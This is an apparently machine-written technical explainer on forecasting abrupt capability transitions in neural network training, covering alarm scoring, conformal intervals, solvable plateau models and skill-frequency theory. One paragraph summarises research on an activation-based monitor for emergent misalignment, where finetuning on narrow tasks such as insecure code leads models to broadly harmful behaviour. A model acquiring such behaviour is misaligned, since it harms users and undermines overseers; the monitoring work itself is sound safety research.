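# Predicting when abrupt transitions will occur in neural network training

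## What it means to forecast a transition in training

During training, a neural network sometimes gains an ability abruptly after a plateau, a long period in which its measured performance barely changes. This abrupt gain is a transition. Forecasting a transition means predicting that it will occur, or when in training it will occur, with a known margin of error.

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many thousands of small updates called steps. At each step, the training program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes the loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, which researchers can test later. A number called the seed fixes the random initial weights, the order of the data, or both,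 so two runs with the same configuration but different seeds train differently. Most work on transitions uses transformers, the architecture behind language models, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Inside a transformer, attention heads carry information between tokens. At each position, a head computes how much information to take from each token up to that point.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to take sixteen random numbers and output the sum of each number and the one before it, modulo 17. The network quickly learned the first output, which is a copy of the first input, but stalled on the rest. The loss stayed high for a long time and then dropped to its optimum within a short span of steps. Every step used 256 new examples, so the network had no fixed training set to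 memorize, and the stall appeared in both the training loss and the test loss.

Gopalani and Hu tracked the share of the head's attention that fell on the tokens each sum needs. It rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8, and was already climbing between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely fell. When they multiplied the attention on the right tokens by ten from the start, the network converged sooner; when they shrank it, the plateau lasted longer. So the slow growth of the attention pattern was delaying the drop in loss. A quantity that moves steadily while the headline metric stays flat is called a progress measure. This one is difficult to use for forecasting because computing it requires knowing the finished attention pattern beforehand, which is easy for modular sums but hard for most things people want from a language model.

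### Whether, when and what

Forecasting a transition can mean predicting whether it will happen in a given run, when it will happen, or what ability it will bring.

Even when everything but the random seed is held fixed, a transition can occur in some training runs and not in others, so the sensible forecast in such cases is a probability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a language model with half a billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds, and continued training on one mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the runs formed two clusters. One stayed near 0% accuracy on the multiple-choice exam because its runs never learned the answer format, while the other reached 25%, the level of random guessing, or better.

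Predicting when a transition will occur requires giving a training step number. Predicting what will change is the hardest of the three, because a rule for detecting a particular ability only works once somebody has named the ability and written a test for it.

The evidence for a forecast can come from earlier checkpoints of the same run, from the configuration and data, or from smaller models. Checkpoints reflect the particular run, including its seed, but they exist only after part of the training is done. The configuration is known before training starts, so a forecast based on it gives the same step for every seed. Smaller models take less compute to train, but the forecaster then has to extrapolate across model size rather than training time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives a much-cited definition based on size, in which an ability is emergent if smaller models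 lack it and larger models have it. A forecast can correctly predict that a larger model will have such an ability without predicting the training step at which it will appear.

### How to score a forecast

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, sets out rules for scoring alarms raised during a training run. Howe developed the rules on grokking runs, then applied them to a set of small transformers that learn to continue repeated text. The definitions are simple, but much of the literature on warning signs does not use them.

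The onset is the step at which the measured ability first meets a stated criterion, such as 50% accuracy in two evaluations in a row. The criterion has to be an absolute number. Howe first used half of each run's maximum, but a single late outlier in one public model's history broke that definition. A run's maximum is also unknown until the run is over. The lead time is the number of steps between the alarm and the onset. An alarm after the onset scores zero, and a run with an onset but no alarm is a miss.

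A false alarm is an alarm in a run where the transition never comes. Such runs can be hard to identify, because a run that stopped too early may have been about to make the transition, in which case the alarm was right. Howe therefore builds blocked runs, in which the capability cannot form, either because the training data lack the pattern that rewards it or because the architecture lacks a layer it needs. The false-alarm rate is the fraction of these runs that set off the alarm. Even if none of ten blocked runs sets off the alarm, the true rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, so a useful estimate requires more runs.

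Forecasters in some other fields count false alarms per unit of time rather than per run. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) checks its alert condition every half hour and reports false alarms per weather station per day. Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, forecasts when a statistical test for price bubbles will start to flag a share. With an alert threshold fixed beforehand on separate data, the system caught 42.5% of episodes, with a median lead of 6.5 days and 1.64 false alerts per share per year. A rate per run suits Howe's setting, where a rule may fire only once per run. A rate per week would probably be more useful to a laboratory watching one long run for dozens of abilities.

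A bare alarm gives no date. For that the forecaster needs an interval, and the usual way to get one is split-conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, lay out as a general recipe. Applied to onsets, it goes like this:

1. Fix a rule for the date, for instance "the onset comes 1,000 steps after the alarm".
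2. Apply the rule to *n* fresh runs, the calibration runs, and write down by how many steps it erred in each.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new run, forecast the rule's date plus or minus that error.

If the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, the interval then contains the onset with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the new run's error is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the joint ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the chosen error is at most α. The guarantee holds even if the rule is bad, but the interval will then be wide.

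Small numbers of runs do bite, however. As *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) spells out, the recipe returns an infinitely wide interval when α is below 1/(*n* + 1), so a 90% interval needs at least nine calibration runs. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. Howe used 15 runs, and by the formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give for the spread, a set of that size has about a one-in-five chance of producing an interval whose true coverage is below 90%. They recommend around 1,000 calibration points, which few people can afford when each point is a training run. And the guarantee lapses once the new run differs in kind, for example through a changed learning rate. Hence the need to measure coverage, the share of held-out runs whose onset actually fell inside the interval. (Coverage is defined only for runs that have an onset. In a blocked run every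 interval is wrong, which is why coverage without a false-alarm rate is half a result.)

### Forecasting and detecting

The rank correlation between alarm times and onsets is a poor summary of how well an alarm forecasts transitions, because it doesn't measure how much warning the alarm gives. It equals 1 when runs alarm in the same order as they make the transition, so a rule that fires in the middle of every jump gets a perfect score but gives no warning. In a pre-registered comparison by Howe, an alarm based on an internal precursor and an alarm based on the training loss both reached a rank correlation of 0.977, but the median lead was 975 steps for the precursor and 50 for the loss.

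Independent work on a different problem shows the same gap. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that a model can acquire from further training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. The monitor estimates the share of misaligned answers from the model's internal activations at each checkpoint. In about 99 of 100 random pairs of one dangerous and one safe checkpoint, the dangerous one gets the higher score. Yet across the 24 runs that crossed the danger threshold, the monitor fired before the crossing in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four, for a median lead of zero. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it as a lightweight screen that triggers fuller testing, which seems right. The monitor's record also depends on whether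 one counts checkpoints or runs. Its five false positives were safe checkpoints in runs that later crossed the threshold, so counting by run would make them early warnings.

To compare the measures in an invented example, suppose five runs make a transition and a sixth is blocked from making one. When some internal structure appears, the precursor rule forecasts that the transition will start 1,000 steps later, give or take 150. When the loss drops below a set value, the loss rule forecasts that the transition will start 50 steps later, give or take 50. Both margins come from nine earlier calibration runs and have nominal 90% coverage.

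| Run | Onset | Precursor alarm | Lead | In interval? | Loss alarm | Lead | In interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,800 | 4,800 | 1,000 | yes | 5,750 | 50 | yes |
| B | 6,100 | 5,200 | 900 | yes | 6,050 | 50 | yes |
| C | 6,400 | 5,150 | 1,250 | no | 6,400 | 0 | yes |
| D | 6,700 | 5,700 | 1,000 | yes | 6,650 | 50 | yes |
| E | 7,200 | 6,300 | 900 | yes | 7,150 | 50 | yes |
| Blocked | none | 5,500 | false alarm | – | none | – | – |

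The loss rule orders the five runs correctly (rank correlation 1), covers all five onsets and raises no alarm on the blocked run. The precursor rule swaps runs B and C (rank correlation 0.9), covers four of the five onsets and raises a false alarm. The loss rule does better on three of the four measures, but it is useless as a warning because its median lead is 50 steps, compared with 1,000 for the precursor rule.

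That doesn't make the precursor rule good. Its one miss is unremarkable, since a true 90% interval misses at least one of five runs about 41% of the time. The false alarm is more worrying because it raises the suspicion that the precursor forms for reasons unrelated to the ability. One blocked run isn't enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, so the next step is to train more of them.

### How the metric moves the onset

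All of this takes the onset as given, and the onset depends partly on how one measures the ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the point about jumps across model size. Suppose an answer consists of *L* tokens and the scorer accepts it only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, exact-match accuracy is roughly *p* to the power *L*. (Tokens aren't really independent, but the approximation reproduces the published curves fairly well.)

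The same arithmetic applies to training time. If per-token accuracy *p* rises linearly from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps, and onset is defined as 50% accuracy on whole answers, then onset comes at step 5,000 for one-token answers, about step 8,700 for five-token answers, and about step 9,330 for ten-token answers. At step 5,000 the ten-token score is 0.1%, which a test of 100 questions will usually record as zero. The result looks like a plateau followed by a jump, although nothing abrupt has happened in the network. Counting the wrong tokens in each answer instead would give a straight line.

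Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 models' arithmetic. The jumps went away when they counted token errors, and with a larger test set the small models scored above chance even under exact match. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and all-or-nothing multiple choice. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) similarly relay that the jump in grokking, where a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training examples, is striking in accuracy but often less so in the loss.

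The choice of metric can create an apparent jump, but some jumps still appear when the metric is changed. In Gopalani and Hu's transformer, the plateau is in the loss itself, which is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored intermediate checkpoints of language models on two multiple-choice exams, using accuracy and two continuous measures, and all three began to improve once the pre-training loss fell below a certain threshold. Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match on long additions with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and their runs still fell into two clusters.

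A forecast should therefore specify the metric, the threshold and the test set before the run begins. Forecasters should also track a continuous measure during the run. If that measure climbs smoothly, anyone can forecast the onset by extending the curve for *p* and raising it to the power *L*, and a more elaborate warning signal has to outperform this baseline. Lead times measured under different criteria are also hard to compare. In the example above, switching from one-token to five-token answers adds about 3,700 steps of apparent warning to any alarm that fires before step 5,000.

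## How long a plateau lasts in models that can be solved

For a few simple models, researchers can solve the equations of training on paper and derive a formula for the length of the plateau. Before the first training step, they can then compute when the transition will begin, using only the learning rate, the data and the size of the initial weights. These models are far simpler than any network in practical use, so a forecaster has to check how much of each formula still holds in a more realistic one.

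### Why two layers stall

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) analyzes linear networks, which only multiply the input by a series of weight matrices. A network with two matrices can't compute anything that a single matrix couldn't, but it trains very differently.

Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent modes. A mode pairs one pattern in the inputs with one pattern in the outputs, and its strength *s* measures how closely the two go together. If the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and the initial weights line up with the modes, each mode trains on its own, and two numbers describe it: *a*, the weight from the input pattern into the hidden layer, and *b*, the weight from there to the output pattern. The network has learned the mode when *ab* = *s*. With a small learning rate η,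 and a prime for the rate of change per step, gradient descent gives

*a*′ = η*b*(*s* − *ab*)

*b*′ = η*a*(*s* − *ab*)

Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so when both are close to zero, neither gets anywhere. Suppose they start out equal, and write *u* for the product *ab*. Then *u*′ = *a*′*b* + *ab*′, which comes to

*u*′ = 2η*u*(*s* − *u*)

While *u* is much smaller than *s*, the bracket is nearly constant and *u* grows exponentially. Exponential growth from a tiny start looks flat for a long time and then steep. As *u* approaches *s*, the bracket shrinks and growth stops, which completes an S-shaped curve. Integrating the equation gives the time *u* takes to get from a starting value *u*₀ to any later value:

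*t* = (1 / 2η*s*) ln[*u*(*s* − *u*₀) / *u*₀(*s* − *u*)]

If *u* starts at a small value ε and the network counts as trained once *u* is within ε of *s*, the learning time is approximately (1/η*s*) ln(*s*/ε). It is inversely proportional to the strength of the mode, *s*, and depends only logarithmically on the initial size, ε.

With *s* = 1 and *u*₀ = 10⁻⁶, the starting value in the simulations by Saxe and colleagues, the product reaches 10% of its final value after 5.8/η steps and 90% after 8.0/η. If it starts a hundred times higher, at 10⁻⁴, it reaches 10% after only 3.5/η steps, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2/η. Smaller initial weights therefore lengthen the plateau without making the rise steeper. Halving *s* roughly doubles both the time to reach 10% and the time from 10% to 90%, so data with several modes of different strengths produce a staircase-shaped loss curve, with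 one drop per mode.

Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare the two-layer equation with its one-layer counterpart in *Position*, a paper that argues for studying models of this kind. With a single weight θ, the equation is θ′ = η(*s* − θ), and learning is fastest at the first step. There is no plateau because no small factor multiplies the gradient. In their version, the growth rate also scales with how strongly the input feature varies, and forecasts from skill frequency are based on this scaling.

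The solution assumes a special starting point, so Saxe and colleagues compared it with simulations that started from small random weights, in both linear networks and networks with a nonlinear activation function. The simulated curves matched the solution reasonably well on a task with 32 input patterns. They caution that the agreement for nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

### Interchangeable units and many dimensions

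Networks with several hidden units can also stall because the units are interchangeable. Theorists study this with a pair of networks, in which a student learns to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher. Saad and Solla derived differential equations for such pairs in 1995. The student's error typically drops quickly, stays on a plateau and then decays exponentially. On the plateau, each of the student's hidden units resembles all of the teacher's units about equally. *Functional Optimisation of Online Algorithms in Multilayer Neural Networks* describes the plateau as time spent near repelling symmetric fixed points, where small differences between the student's units grow until each one specializes.

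For the length of the stay, Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, adopt a formula that Biehl and colleagues derived heuristically in 1996:

plateau length ≈ τ(*c* + ½ ln *N* − ½ ln σ²)

Here *N* is the number of inputs, σ² is the variance of the initial weights, *c* is a constant of order one, and τ is the escape time, in which a small departure from the plateau grows by a factor of *e*. Time is measured in training examples per input. The logarithms arise for the same reason as in the linear network. A student unit starts with a chance overlap of about σ/√*N* with a teacher unit, and this overlap takes a time τ ln(√*N*/σ) to grow exponentially to order one.

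Worschech and Rosenow's new result is a scaling law for τ on uneven data, in which some directions vary much more than others, as in images. For large networks, τ scales as *M*²/η*L*, where *M* is the number of hidden units in both student and teacher and *L* is the number of distinct variances in the data, so doubling the units quadruples the escape time. Raising *L* shortens the plateau and eventually removes it, but slows the final approach to zero error. The plateau lasts even longer when the student has more units than its teacher. In *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021), the plateau's length is proportional to the number of student units, while the error on the plateau doesn't depend on that number.

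Braun, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence*, found the same trade-off in phase retrieval, where the learner must recover a hidden vector from its squared projections. With a power-law spectrum, the learner escapes the plateau in a time of order log *d* in *d* dimensions, and a steeper spectrum makes the escape faster but the final convergence slower. The training loss and the average error in the recovered vector also start to fall at different times. The loss depends mostly on the directions in which the data vary most, so it can fall while the error has hardly changed.

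How does the wait grow with the number of dimensions in general? Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, answer this for tasks with a single unknown direction in *N*-dimensional space. Let *m* be the overlap between the learner's current guess and the true direction, so that *m* = 1 is a perfect answer. A random first guess has *m* of about 1/√*N*. If the average loss depends only on *m*, one can expand it around *m* = 0, and the power of the first term that doesn't vanish is the information exponent *k*. Near the start the gradient is proportional to *m* to the power *k* − 1, so a higher exponent means a weaker initial push. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of fresh examples needed to leave the plateau is

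*N* for *k* = 1, *N* log *N* for *k* = 2, and *N*^(*k* − 1) for *k* ≥ 3.

Once the learner is off the plateau, it needs at most on the order of *N* more examples. For *N* = 1,000 and *k* = 3, that means about a million examples on the plateau and a thousand after it, ignoring constants. This result is a rigorous reason to expect long plateaus followed by fast drops, but it gives only an order of magnitude. It also requires knowing the target function, and Ben Arous and colleagues show that minor changes to the activation function can greatly change the number of examples required.

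These escape times all depend on the learning rule as well as the task. Inoue, Park and Okada report in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units* that the plateau vanishes at low learning rates under natural gradient descent, which corrects each update for how strongly the weights affect the network's output. Language models use yet another learning rule, which also affects how long their plateaus last.

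### Finding the one token that counts

None of the models so far contains attention. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simple model that does. The input is a sequence of *T* tokens, each a random vector with *d* components. The correct output is a fixed matrix *W*\* times the last token, and the other *T* − 1 tokens are irrelevant. The model averages all the tokens, weighted by its attention, and multiplies the average by a matrix *W*. It has to learn both to put its attention on the last token and to match *W* to *W*\*.

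In this toy model the attention scores are free parameters, one per position, whereas a real transformer computes them from the content of the tokens. If attention starts uniform and *W* starts at zero, two numbers capture the whole of training. One is *w*, the extent to which *W* points along *W*\*. The other is Δ, the score of the last token minus the score of any other. The attention on the last token is then

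α = 1 / (1 + (*T* − 1)*e*^(−Δ))

which starts at 1/*T*. Under gradient flow, the idealization of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the two numbers obey

*w*′ = α(√*d* − α*w*)/*d* − (1 − α)²*w* / (*d*(*T* − 1))

Δ′ = α(1 − α)[*w*(√*d* − α*w*)/*d* + (1 − α)*w*² / (*d*(*T* − 1))]

In both lines, the first term is the signal from the relevant token and the second comes from the other tokens. At the start *w* = 0, so Δ′ = 0 and attention does not change, because attending to the relevant token doesn't help until the model uses it. Meanwhile, *w* grows at a rate of only 1/(√*d* *T*), because the relevant token makes up one part in *T* of the average. As *w* grows, attention begins to shift, which makes *w* grow faster. This is the same feedback as in the linear network, with attention replacing one of the layers.

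To estimate the wait, Zucchet and colleagues linearize the equations around the starting point. With λ = 1/(√*d* *T*), they become *w*′ = λ(1 + Δ) and Δ′ = λ*w*. The solution is *w* = sinh(λ*t*) and Δ = cosh(λ*t*) − 1, so both quantities eventually grow like *e*^(λ*t*). Substituting this into the loss and asking when it has fallen by a fraction ε gives the escape time:

*t* = (√*d* *T* / 2) ln(ε√*d* *T*)

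For *d* = 64, *T* = 512 and ε = 0.8, √*d* *T* is 4,096, and the escape time is 2,048 × ln(3,277), or about 16,600. The unit is gradient-flow time, which corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. (The full derivation in the appendix has 2ε inside the logarithm, which gives 18,000.)

In this example, the simulated toy model's plateau is about a third as long as the linearized estimate. Zucchet and colleagues fit its length with 1.51 × *T*^0.99 × *d*^0.49, which gives about 5,600. The linearization assumes that *w* and Δ stay small, but neither is small by the time it predicts escape. The linearized *w* would be about 29 by then, while the finished solution needs only √*d* = 8.

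Keeping the exponential in the attention formula gives a better estimate. While α is small, it is close to *e*^Δ/*T*, and without the minor terms the equations are *w*′ = λ*e*^Δ and Δ′ = λ*we*^Δ. Dividing the second by the first and integrating gives Δ = *w*²/2. The time for *w* to diverge is then √(π/2)/λ, or 1.25√*d* *T*, which is about 5,100 in the example and within 10% of the fitted value. This version has no logarithm, which also fits the simulations, because a logarithm would have raised the fitted exponents to about 1.1 and 0.55.

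By the same calculation, attention on the relevant token has only doubled, from 1/512 to 2/512, when three quarters of the wait is over. *w* climbs from the first step, so it is a better progress measure here. In Gopalani and Hu's transformer, the attention pattern rose visibly during the plateau, so which internal quantity moves early depends on the task.

### Repetition, and what changes in a real transformer

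The escape time depends on how much of the initial attention falls on the relevant token, which increases when that token is repeated. If it appears *B* times in the sequence, uniform attention gives it *B* times the weight, and in theory the escape time is divided by *B*. A fit to the toy model gives an exponent of −0.99, almost exactly the predicted −1.

Repetition across training examples works differently. Zucchet and colleagues replaced the relevant token with one particular vector in a share *p* of the sequences. The model learns what to do with that vector early, this pulls attention to the right position, and everything else then speeds up. The predicted wait is proportional to

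√*d* *T* / √(*p*²*d* + (1 − *p*)²)

For *d* = 64, repeating the vector in half of the sequences shortens the plateau to a quarter of its length, while repeating it in a tenth of them shortens it by only 17%. In the toy model, the speed-up holds even on test data without repetition, but it is temporary because the repetitive data slow later learning.

Zucchet and colleagues then trained actual transformers on the task, moving the relevant token to random positions and marking it with an extra input feature. Their main model had two layers with four heads each and trained with Adam, a standard optimizer that scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The plateau and the abrupt drop were both there, and a power law in *T* and *d* again fit the waits closely. The exponents were different:

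| Model | Training rule | Exponent of *T* | Exponent of *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | gradient flow | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Transformer, two layers, four heads | Adam | 0.80 | 1.29 |
| Transformer, one layer, one head | Adam | 0.57 | 1.31 |
| Transformer, one layer, one head | plain stochastic gradient descent | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| Transformer, relevant token always in the same place | Adam | 0.29 | 1.22 |

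These differences are large enough to make a forecast badly wrong. The toy model predicts that going from *d* = 64 to *d* = 256 will double the wait, but in the two-layer transformer it multiplies the wait by six. The optimizer explains much of the discrepancy in *T*, since plain gradient descent brings that exponent back to about 1, but not the discrepancy in *d*, whose exponent is well above the theoretical ½ in every transformer. A forecaster can therefore take the form of the law from the theory but has to measure the exponents on runs that take little compute and use the same architecture, optimizer and kind of task. Zucchet and colleagues fitted their law to finished runs, so how well such a law extrapolates to an untried setting is still untested.

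Zucchet and colleagues also tried the approach on associative recall, in which the model reads a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys and must output the matching value. Transformers usually solve this with an induction head, which depends on two sparse attention patterns in different layers. When the onset of the transition was defined as 5% accuracy, the wait grew as the vocabulary size to the power 0.79 and the number of pairs to the power 2.25. Doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the wait almost five times as long. They suspect that the 2.25 exponent is so high because the two attention patterns have to form together and each adds its own dependence on sequence length. Both patterns did appear together in their runs, in a single transition. But they proposed this explanation after measuring the exponent, which would have been near 1 under the one-pattern theory.

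Repetition also helped here, by up to a factor of four within a sequence and a factor of two across sequences. Too much repetition hurt, because the model could then score well in training by picking the most frequent value in the list, which fails on test data without repetition.

### A plateau of known height and unexplained length

The single-author preprint *Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) describes a task that is a harder test for these theories. The training data link each six-character string to *K* different four-character targets, and a two-character selector indicates which target is correct in a given example. A small transformer (four layers, about 600,000 weights) receives the string and selector and must produce the correct target.

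Within a few hundred steps the model learns which *K* targets belong to each string, but it ignores the selector and gives those targets equal probability. Its loss then stays at log *K*, about 3.0 for *K* = 20, until it drops to nearly zero. The model thus learns the marginal distribution of targets given the string before it learns the distribution conditional on both the string and the selector. The height of the plateau can be computed before training, and it matched log *K* to within a few percent for every *K* from 3 to 36.

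Sahasrabudhe found that increasing the number of candidates per string, *K*, did not lengthen the plateau when the total number of examples, *D*, was held constant. With 10,000 examples the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps whether *K* was 5 or 36, and with 20,000 it lasted about 3,950. Across ten dataset sizes from 3,000 to 36,000, its length grew as *D* to the power 1.19. Sahasrabudhe describes this faster-than-proportional growth as unexplained. The solved models above do little to explain it, because they either assume an unlimited supply of fresh examples or depend on the data only through its correlations, so dataset size is not one of their variables.

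The finding that the wait increases with *D* seems solid, but the exponent of 1.19 seems unreliable. Most of the runs used a single seed, and where Sahasrabudhe ran three, the standard deviation of the wait was between 22% and 71% of its mean. A separate comparison of architectures in the same preprint gives an exponent of 1.70 for transformers, and the reported waits for *K* = 20 are 3,200, 3,950 and 8,700 steps.

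In the formulas for the linear network and the student-teacher pair, the learning rate η is in the denominator, so a higher learning rate should shorten the plateau. Sahasrabudhe found the opposite. Raising η from 0.0003 to 0.002 should have shortened the plateau by a factor of almost seven, but it grew from 2,100 steps to 7,550, and at 0.005 the model never left it.

Sahasrabudhe attributes this to the noise from estimating gradients on small batches, which a higher learning rate amplifies. The formulas omit this noise. Measurements of the loss surface make the idea plausible. During the plateau the curvature is negative in at least one direction, so the model is at a saddle and can descend without crossing a barrier. For *K* = 20, though, the downhill curvature is about −0.005, compared with 2.8 in the steepest direction. Noise mostly moves the model along the steep directions, which may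 keep it from settling into the shallow descent. Varying the batch size gives weaker support. Measured in examples processed, the plateau was longest for the smallest batches, as the noise explanation predicts, but it was shortest for medium batches and longer again for the largest. Neither experiment varies the noise alone.

The textbook calculation of escape time from negative curvature is off by a factor of more than twenty here. Under plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, a curvature of −0.005 amplifies a small displacement by a factor of *e* every 200,000 steps, but the model left the plateau after only a few thousand. The likely reason is that it was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, which enlarges steps where gradients are small.

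The preprint contains a possible early warning. Sahasrabudhe shuffled the selectors within a batch and measured how much the loss increased. While the model ignores the selector, shuffling makes no difference. The increase became detectable before the loss dropped, with an average lead of 0.52 of the total wait (standard deviation 0.14). Sahasrabudhe traces the change to one attention head in the first layer that passes on the selector. Disabling that head mid-transition raised the loss by 1.72 for *K* = 20, more than disabling any other head. Disabling it before the transition raised the loss by only 0.02, so the evidence that the head forms halfway through the wait comes from the shuffling test, not from disabling the head.

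The theory of sparse attention suggests that something internal should move first, but no theory gives the fraction of one half, and some of the lead comes from the choice of thresholds. The alarm triggers when shuffling raises the loss by 0.1, whereas the onset requires the loss to fall by half of log *K*, which is 1.5 for *K* = 20. Average accuracy also started to climb during the plateau. For *K* = 20, it was 8% about halfway through the wait and 19% three quarters of the way through, compared with 5% for guessing among the candidates. A low threshold on the ordinary accuracy curve might have given much of the same warning.

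The preprint also includes something close to a blocked run. The loss of a two-layer linear network trained on the same data stayed at log *K* for 30,000 steps, because the network cannot combine the string and the selector as the task requires. The shuffling test correctly detected no precursor, but a linear network has no attention heads in which one could form. A transformer trained with uninformative selectors would be a better check for false alarms.

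## How often a skill appears in the data

Most of the solved models describe a network learning a single task. Ordinary text contains a huge number of patterns, some of which appear in almost every sentence and others in one sentence in a million. A common pattern contributes more to the gradient, so a network should learn it sooner. If this effect is regular enough, a forecaster could count how often a skill is useful in the data and calculate, before training starts, when the network will learn it.

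### Many jumps under a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, built a theory on this idea. They wanted to explain why the overall loss of language models falls smoothly while particular abilities appear abruptly. Their theory makes three assumptions:

1. Networks learn discrete skills (they call them quanta), and at any moment a network either has a given skill or lacks it.
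2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
3. Skill frequency, the share of training examples on which a skill lowers the loss, follows a power law. The *k*-th most useful skill has a frequency *p* proportional to *k*^(−(α + 1)), for some positive α.

If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it, a network that has learned the first *n* skills still has extra loss on every example that needs a later one. Its remaining loss is therefore proportional to the sum of the later skills' frequencies, which is roughly *n*^(−α)/α. Learning one more skill removes only about α/*n* of the remaining loss. With α = 0.4, the hundredth skill lowers the remaining loss by about 0.4%, which is too little to notice on a plot of the total loss.

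Michaud and colleagues also assume that the time to learn a skill is proportional to 1/*p*, reasoning that a rarer skill has a proportionally smaller gradient. The number of skills learned after *S* steps then grows as *S*^(1/(α + 1)), and the remaining loss shrinks as *S*^(−α/(α + 1)). With α = 0.4, training for ten times as many steps yields about five times as many skills and roughly halves the remaining loss.

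They tested the theory on an artificial task called multitask sparse parity. The parity of a group of bits is 0 if the group contains an even number of ones and 1 otherwise. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, followed by 100 random task bits. The control bit that is on selects one of 500 subtasks, and each subtask is to compute the parity of its own fixed set of three task bits. The network has to learn from examples which three bits matter. With α = 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about a third of the data, and the rarest appears 6,000 times less often, or about once in a batch of 20,000 examples.

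Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer for 200,000 steps. The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped, with more frequent subtasks generally dropping earlier. The total loss fell smoothly. A smooth total loss can therefore be the sum of hundreds of transitions, but it isn't evidence of them, because gradual learning would look the same.

### A learning time for each skill

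Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive the 1/*p* rule from a model they can solve. They give the model a ready-made function for each subtask, which outputs the correct parity on that subtask and zero on the others. Two weights multiply each function, and the model only has to grow their product, *R*, from a small starting value *R*₀ to a target *S*. Because each example belongs to a single subtask, the skills don't affect one another. Each product follows the same S-shaped curve as a mode in the two-layer linear network, but with its growth rate multiplied by the skill's frequency, *p*. If the onset is the time when *R* reaches a fraction ε of its target, it comes at

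*t* = (1 / 2η*pS*) ln[(*S*/*R*₀ − 1) / (1/ε − 1)]

The frequency appears only in the factor in front, so a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long to reach any threshold. For example, take η = 0.01, *S* = 1 and *R*₀ = 0.0001, and put the onset at 5% of the target. The logarithm is then 6.27, which gives these times in steps:

| | Skill in 10% of examples | Skill in 1% of examples |
|---|---|---|
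| Reaches 5% of its target | 3,130 | 31,300 |
| Reaches 95% of its target | 6,080 | 60,800 |

When the common skill is almost fully learned, the rare one has reached only 0.03% of its target, although it has been growing since the first step. Each skill reaches its onset after the same number of relevant examples, but the rare skill's examples take ten times as long to accumulate.

A real network has no ready-made functions and has to learn which bits matter. Nam and colleagues account for this with a single constant, fitted to a network trained on one subtask, which slows the learning predicted by the equation by a factor of 22. With the constant fixed, they predicted the learning curves of a two-layer network trained on five subtasks, the most common of which was 13 times as frequent as the rarest. The predicted onsets were close to the observed ones. This counts as a forecast because they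 fitted the constant on a separate run, although the architecture and the kind of task were the same. The network took longer than predicted to finish learning each skill, because several hidden units contribute to it and some of them learn slowly.

The onsets also followed the predicted power law in a transformer trained on five subtasks with a steeper frequency distribution. Under that law, the fifth subtask's onset comes about 21 times as late as the first.

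When the training set is finite, frequency also helps to predict whether a skill will appear at all. The two-layer network learned a subtask once its training set contained about 800 examples of it. With that threshold, a skill needed in one of every 10,000 examples requires a training set of about eight million examples.

### Rare skills that wait their turn

The factor of ten in the worked example depends on the optimizer. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used Adam to train a two-layer network on two unrelated parities, one ten times rarer than the other. The rare parity took only about twice as long to learn as the common one. The network made little progress on the rare parity until it had finished learning the common one, and then improved quickly. Liu and colleagues call this the domino effect.

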